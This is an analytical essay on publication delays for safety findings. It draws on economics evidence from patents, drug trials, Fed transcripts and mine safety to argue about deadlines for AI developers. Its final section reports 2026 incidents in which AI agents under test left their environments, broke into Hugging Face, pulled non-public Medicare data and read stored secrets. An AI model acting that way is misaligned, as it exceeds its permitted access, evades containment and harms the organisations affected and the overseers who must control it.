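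The FDA approved the drug Tavneos in 2021 for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, after some of its own experts had objected that the safety data were too limited. It ordered a further study of 300 patients to measure liver damage, among other risks, but by autumn 2025 only 21 had enrolled. The FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused. Section 801 gives the manufacturer a year to post the study's results after the last patient's final visit, so with 279 patients still to enroll, that year had not begun.

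## How fast secrets lose their value, and what early publication costs their owners

A company that publishes on the last permitted day keeps its promise but still makes the public wait. The delay protects the company only if it would have lost more by publishing earlier. Economists have tried to measure that loss by studying changes in government rules about what inventors or drug companies must reveal, or when.

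### Patents that came out sooner

American patent applications stayed secret for an average of about three and a half years in 2000, before the United States began publishing them at 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to warn that the change would harm inventors and stifle the flow of new inventions.

Inventors themselves seemed less worried. Patent office records for applications filed between the change and the end of 2005, and later granted, show that about 85 per cent of the inventors who could have refused early publication did not. Congress had added the exception for purely American filings as a concession to small inventors, but small American inventors refused about as often as large companies. Among American inventors, the more often later patents cited an invention, the less likely its owner was to have refused early publication. Refusals were twice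 as common in computing and communications as in chemicals, so secrecy may matter more in the fields closest to AI.

These inventors had all applied for patents, accepting that their inventions would be published if the patents were granted. A company that depended on secrecy would not have applied. The records therefore show only that few people who were already willing to disclose thought a longer period of secrecy was worthwhile.

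Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, measured how earlier publication affected others. They matched 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with European Patent Office applications for the same inventions. The European office had always published at 18 months, so the new law changed the publication date only for the American applications. After the change, the American patents received 14.7 per cent more citations from later patents in the ten years after publication, and the time until their first few citations fell by 25 to 29 per cent. Very similar patents also overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer inventors were unknowingly repeating each other's work.

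The law brought publication forward by about two years according to the working paper, and by about a year and a half according to the journal version (Hegde and colleagues, 2023).

The owners of these twins had already let the European office publish the invention, so the American law mostly made it easier to find. The comparison therefore can't show what an owner loses when a real secret comes out. Another part of the study comes closer by looking at companies' spending on research and development (R&D). Companies in fields where patents had taken longest to emerge saw the biggest change, and those whose patents came out about 16 months earlier raised their spending by 4 per cent. The working paper says only that publication "possibly" increases R&D, but the result doesn't support the warning that early publication would discourage it.

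An average can hide losses at some companies, though. In *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, Kim and Valentine (2021) studied the same law and separated companies by how much they stood to learn and to reveal. Innovation rose at companies whose rivals disclosed more and fell at companies whose own disclosures reached their competitors. Opponents of early publication fear this loss, and a good average result doesn't compensate the companies that suffer it.

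Some companies nevertheless choose to publish early. *Deterrent Disclosure* (Glaeser and Landsman, 2019) finds that applicants in more competitive industries speed up the publication of their patents, and argues that they do so to discourage rivals. A published application shows competitors that someone else got there first. This deters them only because a patent may follow. An AI test result can't be patented, so the patent studies probably understate how much publication would harm an AI developer.

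### Eleven thousand secret inventions

Evidence of the opposite kind comes from the Second World War, when some inventors were not allowed to publish. In July 1940, Congress empowered the patent office to order applicants to keep an invention secret while disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials. It granted no patent while an order lasted and offered no appeal, and from 1941 inventors who disclosed their inventions in breach of an order could go to prison for two years. The office cancelled nearly all the orders at once, effective 30 November 1945.

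*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses that mass cancellation to compare long secrecy with short. An application from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for a few months. Gross compares each with ordinary patents of the same type and year. Among companies that had no wartime research contract, secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference came from patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and it faded after that. Gross concludes that long secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but that nobody permanently forgot the originals.

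The orders also hurt their recipients. Companies that had a large share of their applications in a field kept secret were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without a government customer suffered most. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. Terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they appeared as often as terms from the other patents.

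These losses don't measure the cost of voluntary secrecy. The orders took away patents and often the right to sell, so a company could be worse off for reasons unrelated to what its rivals knew.

The same study is better evidence on how long a secret can last. Before 1945, new words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in patents and books than other new words. Their use then jumped and stayed higher for at least a decade. Inventions that the government had hidden for up to five years were still new to outsiders, who wanted them. A secret loses value when rivals find the same thing or something better, not merely because time passes. That took longer in wartime than it would have in peace, because leakers faced prison and much of industry was busy with other work.

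### How rivals use a failed trial

Patents describe inventions that worked. Safety findings are more like failed drug trials, which give rivals a warning and no recipe.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed drug projects in phase 2 trials from 1997 to 2014. When a competitor abandoned a project that relied on the same technology, other companies became 23 per cent more likely to drop theirs. If the competitor's drug also treated the same disease, the rate more than doubled. A failure in the same disease with a different technology made no difference on average, although it left the remaining competitors a larger share of the market. Companies treated these failures as scientific information. Krieger estimates that if they had not learned from them, they would have run phase 2 trials for another 1,683 quarters in total, and that this learning redirected more than $2 billion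 of research spending.

News of a failure is therefore valuable, but publishing it helps rivals more than it hurts the company that failed. That company has already spent its money, and keeping quiet would only let its competitors waste theirs. If the battery company publishes its overcharging test, a rival with a similar electrolyte may redesign its charger. The battery company then loses the advantage it would have gained from fires in the rival's products, which is a poor reason for a legislature to let it delay publication.

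The wider effects on drug development are more troubling. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, studied the 2007 act that required sponsors to post trial results. Medical journals had been pushing academics to register their trials since 2004, so the act added the most new information in diseases where companies ran most of the research. There, companies suspended more projects after the act and started fewer new ones. Across all diseases, the likelihood of suspending a project rose by about 5 per cent. Companies short of money reacted more strongly, as one would expect if they were using others' results to avoid expensive mistakes.

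The drugs also seem to have become safer, as serious side effects fell at companies working on the more affected diseases. Hsu and colleagues tried to compare the two effects using the years of healthy life lost to each disease. They calculated that in one group of diseases, where development had slowed, the burden would have been 8.27 per cent (7.6 million years) smaller if investment had kept pace. In a second comparison, between diseases with more and fewer serious side effects, better drugs had reduced the burden by 8.76 per cent. The two figures come from different groups of diseases, so subtracting one from the other would mean little, but they suggest that the loss from abandoned projects could be as large as the gain in safety. Since many sponsors were ignoring the act, stricter enforcement might have made both effects bigger.

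### Waiting for someone else's results

A publication rule can also change what companies do before anyone publishes. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) compared drug trials before and after the clearer regulations of January 2017.

| | Before 2017 | After the regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trials with results out within 24 months of completion | 68% | 78% |
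| The same, for unsuccessful trials | 60% | 75% |
| The same, for successful trials | 85% | 92% |
| Median time to complete a phase 2 trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year | nearly 70% | under 50% |
| Active sites in a cancer phase 2 trial after two years | about 8 | fewer than 4 |

The first three rows show more publication, especially of failures, but they are based on a looser test than the one-year deadline, which most sponsors missed. The other rows show companies moving more slowly.

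The paper explains this with a simple model of two companies that can each run a trial now or wait. If their drugs work in similar ways, both companies learn a lot from one trial, and each would like the other to pay for it. Going second becomes more attractive as the first company's result becomes more likely to be made public. Even when the drugs have nothing in common, waiting lets a company find out whether its rival has already captured the market. Cunningham and colleagues describe the before-and-after comparisons as only suggestive, since trials might have become slower or more expensive for other reasons. Their more specific evidence is that companies were less likely to start a phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished without reporting, but only from 2017, when they could expect those results to appear.

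An AI developer that expects a competitor to publish its tests for dangerous abilities might likewise do less testing of its own. Delaying publication would reduce this temptation, because a developer that waited a year for the results would fall behind. This is a better economic argument for delay than the usual one about protecting secrets, but it applies only where one company's tests are informative about another's product. Cunningham and colleagues found that drug companies learned about a drug's prospects mainly from other drugs that worked by the same mechanism. A test of one model may reveal little about how another developer's model behaves, particularly if the two have different safeguards.

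Wang (2024), a working paper, reports that rules on disclosing failures benefit sponsors in areas where they had little expertise, while sponsors with more knowledge to lose start fewer trials. This resembles Kim and Valentine's result for patents. Disclosure hurts leading companies and helps those behind them, and few AI developers are at the front.

Companies' behaviour is another clue to what early publication costs them. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that companies became 13 per cent less likely to report their own trial results when regulators approved a competitor's drug. The timing of an approval is partly luck, so the approval probably caused the drop in reporting. In an earlier draft, Kao found that companies feared helping their rivals and comparing badly with them, and that they delayed results a rival might use to attack their future patents.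 Kao estimated in the same draft that, without the effect of competition, companies would have reported the results of another 1,374 trials.

*Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures*, a Rotterdam School of Management news item about work by Chandrika Rathee, reports that drug companies tend to post results faster when competition intensifies. Kao's draft, by contrast, found that competition reduced reporting for both strong and weak projects. That counts against reconciling the two findings by supposing that companies hurry to publish successes and hold back failures.

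### A delay worked out with assumed numbers

None of these studies estimates how quickly a particular secret loses its value. To see why that matters, assume some numbers. Let V be what the firm loses if it publishes on the first day, and H what the public loses if it never learns the finding. The secret has a half-life of c months, so the loss from publishing it halves every c months. The finding's usefulness to the public has a half-life of p months. If the firm publishes after L months, the combined cost is

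V × 2^(−L/c) + H × (1 − 2^(−L/p))

As the delay grows, the first part shrinks because the firm has less left to lose, and the second part grows because the public learns the finding when it is less useful. Suppose c is 4 months, p is 12 months, and V and H are both 100.

| Delay | Firm's loss | Public's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 months | 59.5 | 15.9 | 75.4 |
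| 9.5 months | 19.3 | 42.2 | 61.5 |
| 12 months | 12.5 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| 24 months | 1.6 | 75.0 | 76.6 |
| 10 years | 0.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The total cost is lowest with a delay of about 9.5 months. It barely changes between 9.5 and 12 months, so a legislature with these numbers could choose a one-year delay without doing much harm. A ten-year delay would be almost as bad as publishing on the first day, but the public would bear nearly all of the cost instead of the firm.

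The best delay comes from comparing what one more month saves the firm with what it costs the public. At the start, these amounts are proportional to V/c and H/p. Waiting is worthwhile only if V/c is larger. Since the firm's saving shrinks faster than the public's loss, the two eventually become equal, and at that point the firm should publish. For c smaller than p, this gives

best delay = log₂(Vp / Hc) ÷ (1/c − 1/p)

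With the numbers above, log₂ 3 is about 1.585, and dividing it by one sixth gives 9.5 months.

If the public has three times as much at stake as the firm (H = 3V), V/c and H/p are equal on the first day. After that, the public loses more from each month of delay than the firm saves, so publishing at once gives the lowest total loss. If H is twice V, the best delay is about three and a half months.

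The result changes if the secret stays valuable for as long as the finding stays useful, or longer. The finding then loses value at least as fast as the secret does, so no intermediate delay is best. The firm should publish immediately if H is greater than V, and never if V is greater than H. If they are equal, either choice is as good as the other. An example is a report that contains both a battery recipe that stays valuable for twenty years and a fire risk that matters for the five years people own the battery. Redacting the recipe would suit that report better than any delay.

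### Legal periods at the pace of AI

The illustration's four-month half-life is based on an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The group estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A lead in performance therefore seems to be short-lived.

The lag is an imperfect stand-in for a secret's half-life. It measures when someone else reaches similar results, but a competitor can do that by a different method while the first developer's method stays hidden and useful for its next model. The lag may also overstate the half-life, because a developer's closest competitors usually keep their models closed too and may catch up sooner than the open ones. A four-month lag also doesn't mean that the secret loses half its value in four months. If customers treated the open model as a full substitute, the lead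 would be worth nothing as soon as that model arrived.

Another measure, METR's estimate of the longest task a model can complete half the time, changes at a similar speed. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length has been doubling roughly every four months. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the rate for the newest models is uncertain. If the four-month doubling held, the periods in existing rules would compare with AI progress as follows.

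| Existing period | Doublings of task length | Share of value left in a secret with a four-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's 90 days for a software flaw | about 0.7 | about 60% |
| One year for US clinical trial results | 3 | 12.5% |
| 18 months for a patent application | 4.5 | about 4% |
| Three years, roughly the longest ordinary wait for US trial results | 9 | about 0.2% |
| Ten years for a chemical secret | 30 | about a billionth |

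Thirty doublings would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person more than 120,000 years. Nobody can sensibly extend the trend that far, but the mismatch would remain even if progress were much slower. If task length doubled only once a year, it would still grow about a thousandfold in ten years, and a safety finding published then would describe a system that few people remembered.

The formula shows why a period that suits one industry can be wrong for another. Multiplying both half-lives by the same number multiplies the best delay by that number too. If a chemical's name lost half its secret value in five years and a finding about the chemical lost half its usefulness in fifteen, the best delay with V equal to H would be almost twelve years, close to the ten that Congress chose. AI has different half-lives, so this calculation does not support a ten-year delay for AI.

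How long a finding about an AI model stays useful is harder to guess than how long the secret lasts. A test result may lose most of its practical value once the developer withdraws the model, possibly within months. If both half-lives were four months, publishing at once or never publishing would be at least as good as any delay. If p were six months instead and V equaled H, the best delay would be about seven months. But an old result can still help people judge whether the developer's tests predicted what happened, and people may keep using a downloaded model for years. Those uses lengthen p. With V equal to H, they also lengthen the best delay, but the public then has more to lose by waiting, and H should be larger too.

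The calculation gives some support to proposals to publish AI findings after a few months, and hardly any to delays of several years. But its result depends on V and H, and nobody has measured either for an AI evaluation.

### What the formula leaves out

Adding the two losses assumes that a dollar of lost profit matters as much as a dollar of harm to someone who never agreed to the risk. Those who want safety findings published at once reject that assumption, which the formula does not justify. Someone who counts harm to customers at three times its dollar value would publish immediately in the first example.

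The formula also counts the firm's whole loss as a loss to society. Much of that loss may be a gain to a competitor who sells more or avoids a mistake, as in Krieger's drug trials. A legislature that cared about total welfare would subtract that gain from V, which would shorten the best delay. The case for keeping V large is that companies might otherwise invest less, test less or wait for each other. The formula can't capture that because it covers a single finding and assumes the firm has already run the test.

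Harm may not follow a smooth curve either. A faulty battery might rarely catch fire in its first year and often in its third, so a warning after twelve months would still prevent most of the fires. A model that helps somebody plan an attack might cause all its harm on one day. Early publication of a method for making a weapon endangers the public, and neither V nor H includes that danger.

Someone has to estimate V and c. The firm knows its secret best, but it gains by overstating both. EPA's rejections of confidentiality claims are a reason to be cautious about companies' own estimates. Observers could check some claims afterwards. If a developer said a method would stay valuable for three years and a rival published the same method after five months, a regulator could be more skeptical of the developer's next estimate.

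Allowing redaction would lower V, because the firm could withhold the part that rivals want. In the first example, cutting V by two thirds would make immediate publication the best choice, provided that the redacted version still contained what the public needed to know.

Giving a regulator early access can have the opposite effect by lowering H. Suppose the public has three times as much at stake as the firm, so the firm should publish at once. If officials read the finding on the first day and can prevent two thirds of the harm by ordering a repair or a recall, H falls to the level of V, and the best delay before public release rises from zero to 9.5 months. If officials can only file the report, H doesn't change and the firm should still publish on the first day.

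## Whether late publication still holds anyone to account

A safety finding warns people about a product and also records how the company behaved. The half-life calculation covers only the warning, which becomes less useful as the product ages. A manager who knows that the public will read the record in five years may behave better today, which would protect people before the finding is published. Delay is much easier to defend if this happens.

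### What accountability needs

Accountability has three conditions. Someone must be able to judge what the company did, which takes enough detail to tell a careless decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly. Someone must have the power to impose a consequence, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a lost sale. And the people responsible must still be in a position to face that consequence. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of what companies tell investors about AI, stresses the power to impose consequences and argues that transparency alone is not enough.

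Delay weakens punishment and deterrence more than it weakens the public's ability to judge a company. Under rule C, the public reads the battery report on 31 December 2032. Readers can then judge the company at least as well as they could have in 2027, because they also know how many fires followed. But punishing the company is harder by then, and the managers who kept the battery on sale may have left. The prospect of publication also won't deter companies that doubt it will happen, and the unreported clinical trials give them some reason for doubt.

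### Five years late: the Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence that distant publication changes behaviour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

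Economists can compare what the same people said when they expected permanent secrecy with what they said when they expected publication in five years. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested something close to that prediction. Members rarely voted against Greenspan, so they looked at whether members disagreed with his proposals during discussion in 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. Members disagreed less often after 1993. An earlier version under the same title, Meade and Stasavage (2004), found the change in opinions on both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's leaning about its next move.

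A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because the economy also changed in those years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, therefore compared newcomers with veterans. They reasoned that newcomers still have reputations to make and should react more strongly to publicity, while a change in the economy affects every member. They studied the 19 members serving in October 1993 over the four years before and after that month, and used software to sort the members' words into topics.

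They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, mostly from prepared notes. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates. The table shows how newcomers changed relative to colleagues with twenty more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the committee's average before November 1993.

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
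|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | 48% more | 78% more |
| Statements made | No clear change | 34% fewer |
| Questions asked | No clear change | 52% fewer |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not estimated | 3.5% higher |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly and argued less. They raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy, but when discussing interest rates they kept to a narrower range and sounded more like their colleagues. Hansen and colleagues repeated the test as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found almost none of these differences, so newcomers were probably not already moving in this direction before the real change.

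The evidence for better preparation is firmer than the evidence for conformity, which relies on a probability of not dissenting estimated from the topics members talked about. When Hansen and colleagues instead used Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken disagreement, the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer statistically significant, though it pointed the same way.

Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring influence, meaning how much the topics one member raised turned up later in what the others said. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the benefit of preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. However, a newcomer who guessed what Greenspan would want to discuss next would also score well on this measure. The researchers do not claim that interest rate decisions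 improved.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates that publication made committee members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, helping in recessions but doing some harm in booms. The estimate comes from a mathematical model, fitted to meetings from 1970 to 2008, in which members want to look competent and unbiased. In the model, the improvement came mainly from members suppressing their own leanings towards high or low interest rates to look impartial. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that some members always know the true state of the economy.

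The two studies also differ on which officials felt the pressure. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that a typical governor cared more about reputation than a typical regional president did, whereas Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they left the governors out.

Members may also have moved their real arguments out of the recorded meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan visited governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that this explains their findings, because the regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer such conversations. A company has far more freedom to move a discussion, because its engineers can talk by phone and no custom obliges them to settle safety questions in a recorded meeting.

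These studies show that people may react to publication five years away, which is encouraging for supporters of delay. They also show that a five-year delay doesn't fully protect frank discussion, though that protection is a common argument for delay. They can't show how much difference a shorter delay would have made, because the Fed moved from permanent secrecy to a five-year lag and has never tried anything else.

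The Bank of England found a way to keep some of the benefit of late publication with fewer drawbacks. Its interest rate committee debated freely on the first day of its meetings and read out prepared positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. A regulator could similarly require a company to publish its final safety decisions and the reasons for them, while leaving the preliminary discussion private.

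### Two years late: banks that borrow from the Fed

The Fed also runs the discount window, which makes short-term loans to sound banks that need cash. Banks dislike using it because others may take the loan as a sign of trouble, a problem that Liberty Street Economics' *The Recent Rise in Discount Window Borrowing* calls stigma. Since July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis, has required the Fed to publish each borrower's name and loan size about two years after the loan.

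This delay exists to spare the borrower a run by its depositors, which is also why supervisors' warnings are kept secret. Two years later the news is usually harmless, and sometimes the bank has already failed. First Republic Bank borrowed heavily from the Fed's discount window in March 2023 and failed on 1 May. The Fed did not have to publish that quarter's loans until 31 March 2025, 23 months after the failure.

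Late publication does more to hold the Fed itself to account. The Fed decided whom to lend to and on what terms, and two years later Congress can still question its officials about the loans.

Evidence about the banks comes mostly from an earlier release. In March 2011, after news organisations had sued, the Fed published the names of banks that had borrowed during the financial crisis. In a preliminary draft, *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures*, Kleymenova (2013) found that these disclosures lowered the banks' cost of capital. Investors accepted lower returns on the banks' debt, and the gap between buying and selling prices for their shares narrowed. The delayed disclosures seem to have reassured investors more than they alarmed them.

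The banks in that study borrowed believing that nobody would ever publish their names, so it can't show whether a bank behaves differently when it knows the publication date beforehand. Liberty Street Economics reports that borrowing rose notably from 2022, when the two-year rule had been in force for more than a decade, so the prospect of being named does not stop banks from using the window. But we can infer little from the rise about how strong the deterrent is, because more banks may also have needed cash.

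### Within days: safety records at American mines

Prompt publicity has had a measurable effect on physical safety. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia on 5 April 2010, Congress responded by adding a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act. *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, describes the rule. Companies that operate mines and file reports with the SEC must include safety violations, related penalties and legal actions, and deaths in their regular reports to investors. If inspectors issue an order because of imminent danger, the company must announce it within four business days.

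The government had been publishing these records on a mine safety website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. The new law only put them where investors would see them. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't. After the law took effect, citations for safety violations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent in the first group, relative to the second. Output per hour worked also fell slightly, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

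Mines report their own injuries, so some of the fall in reported injuries could be under-reporting. But federal inspectors write the citations, and the lower output suggests that companies were taking more care. The researchers also checked whether public anger after the disaster had put more pressure on the larger, listed companies. Listed and unlisted companies had followed similar trends for the previous ten years and had responded similarly to the safety law Congress passed in 2006 after earlier fatal accidents.

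Investors seem to have penalised companies that announced imminent danger orders. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 per cent on the announcement, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment.

The study compares prominent information with obscure information, so it is only indirect evidence about delay. But if an up-to-date record on a little-visited government website had less effect than the same record in a financial report, a six-year-old test result in an archive will probably have even less.

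Pressure from investors also has limits. Allmendinger and colleagues found that in half of the 1,901 AI incidents they matched to SEC filings, the company had never disclosed that kind of risk. Companies disclosed risks of system failure far more often than risks of harm to society. Investors punish a company mainly for harm that may cost it money, and a battery fire is more likely to do that than a gradual loss of trust in the news.

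### Would a late record restrain a company?

Late publication exposes central bankers more personally than company managers. Central bank transcripts attribute every remark to a named person, and the people who read them five years later belong to the small professional circle where that person hopes to be respected or employed. A company's safety report normally names only the company.

The transcript evidence therefore applies most directly to public officials, such as the regulator who reads the battery report in confidence. It somewhat supports the idea that a fixed publication date would push officials to act, because an official deciding whether to order a recall in 2027 may well want another public post in 2032.

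Managers can leave before a report is published. If 15 per cent of a company's managers leave each year, the chance that a particular manager is still there at publication is about 85 per cent under rule B, where the lag is 376 days, and 39 per cent under rule C. After ten years it is 20 per cent. Leaving needn't end a manager's responsibility, since a bad reputation can follow someone to a new employer, but only if there is a record of who made the decision.

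Companies usually last longer than their managers. Psaty and Kronmal published Merck's 2001 count of deaths in 2008, three years after the company's 2001 chief executive had stepped down. Merck still existed and had agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over rofecoxib. But the timing of publication had little to do with the settlement, since injured patients had sued after Merck withdrew the drug and their lawyers had obtained the internal documents. Companies can also move their liabilities. In 2015 DuPont transferred its Teflon business to a new company, Chemours, and the two later fought in court over who should bear the cost of PFOA.

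Legal time limits are a greater obstacle, because they can expire before anyone outside knows there is a case. A federal agency generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that this period starts when a fraud happens, not when the agency discovers it. If the battery company falsely assures customers on 15 April 2027 that its tests have found no fault, and this breaks a federal law with the usual five-year limit, the agency has until 15 April 2032 to seek a penalty. Under rule C, the public can't read the test report until more than eight months after that deadline.

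The people burned on 10 June 2027 would be worse off. Many American states allow two or three years to sue over an injury. Some start the period only when the victim could reasonably have discovered the cause, but someone hurt by a burning battery knows the cause that day. With a two-year limit, they would have to sue by 10 June 2029, three and a half years before they could read the company's proof that the battery was dangerous. They could sue on time and ask the court to make the company hand over its tests, as the rofecoxib patients did, but some would not find a lawyer to take the case without the report.

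Publishing a safety finding also has fewer consequences once a company has withdrawn the product. Customers can't refuse to buy a battery that the company stopped selling four years earlier, and a regulator can't order changes to it. Customers can avoid the company's other products, although many will assume that the newer ones are safer. The same would be true of an AI model that its developer had already replaced. Prompt publicity does seem to influence AI companies, since Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that developers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit exposed those gaps.

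Nobody appears to have measured whether companies make their products safer because they expect their findings to become public years later. The transcripts concern individuals in public office, the bank loans concern a disclosure that nobody expected, and the mine records were published without delay. Together, these cases make it plausible that delayed publication has some effect on companies, though probably a weaker one than it had on the Fed's committee.

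A legislature that wanted to allow delay could repair some of the damage by requiring each withheld finding to carry the name of the executive who decided what to do about it, much as Navaie would name the people who approve a restriction. The engineer who raised the doubt should not be named, because the newcomers at the Fed were the ones who went quiet. The legislature could also suspend the time limits for penalties and lawsuits until the finding becomes public. A company that asked for five years of secrecy would then face five more years of possible claims, so it might ask for less time.

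## How long AI developers' findings have taken to become public

No law yet sets a deadline for AI developers to publish accounts of incidents, so the 2026 record shows how long publication takes when developers mostly choose the date themselves. Between January and July, AI agents from several companies acted on outside systems without authorisation. The companies, the affected organisations and outside investigators have since published enough dates to measure most of the publication delays.

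### Seven cases from 2026

The agents were taking tests or working through training tasks, and nobody had told them to act on the real systems they reached. Where the table gives no date, the published accounts don't give one either.

| Case | Event | Developer learned | Those affected learned | Government learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one organisation | January | August | No date given | No date given | 9 September |
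| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | No date given | 30 July |
| OpenAI, a German wiki | Spring | No date given | No date given | No date given | 4 September |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | No date given | No date given | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from an email sent the day before | 11 September, through the agency that runs the portal | 24 September |
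| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | During the attack | By 16 July | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI, 26 August in full |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25–28 July | No date given | No date given | The institute is a government body | By 5 August |

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of that year's incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, dates the intrusion to 10–12 July. Tom's Hardware places it on the weekend of 11 July, and the agents kept exchanging messages until 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July,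 when it contacted Hugging Face about a problem it had found in its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) published a notice the next day.

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme and retrieved non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives the date as 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, gives about 4 or 5 am on 19 June. Both are right, because San Francisco was 17 hours behind. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 83 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* has an extra day because it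 counts from the American date to the Australian one. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) dates the public news to 24 September.

Google's case became public on 18 September. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had published its findings by 5 August. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reproduces a journalist's post from that day that links to them.

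### Most of the delay came before discovery

Publication lag starts on the day of discovery, but the people affected are exposed from the day of the event. The next table shows the two periods separately. It omits the wiki because OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of the activity there.

| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to publication | What led to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
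| Anthropic, January | 6 to 8 months | 9 to 39 days | Preparation for an outside review |
| Anthropic, from April | About 3 months for the earliest | 6 days | OpenAI's notice of 21 July |
| Google | 2 to 3 months | About 7 weeks | A newspaper report |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 43 days | The Australian prime minister's announcement |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Up to 10 days | 1 day for a notice, 37 for the full report | The victim's notice |
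| UK AI Security Institute | No date given | 11 days at most | The institute's own decision |

Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest April incident and six days to publish it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began searching old test records on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in the company's files since the spring. Anthropic accepts that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have exposed the problem sooner.

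The January case took even longer to become public. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a separate batch, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. Infosecurity Magazine reports that publication came on 9 September and that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases.

Ten days is a generous figure for OpenAI, which had warnings long before it linked its models to the Hugging Face breach. Its agents first reached the internet from their test environment on 26 May. An internal team noticed problems within days, but the tests continued. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they also continued after an alert in June. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected service. Four days later the agents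 were using it again to coordinate. If the finding was that OpenAI's agents could leave their test environment, the company made it in late May and published it about three months later.

The reports of 26 August were also the first to make those warnings public. The July notice quickly warned other companies what the models could do, but anyone who wanted to judge OpenAI's conduct had to wait five more weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relies on the later report for the early signals and for the finding that the agents had read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. That delay seems reasonable for an investigation of this size, with two outside groups taking part.

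### What pushed the findings out

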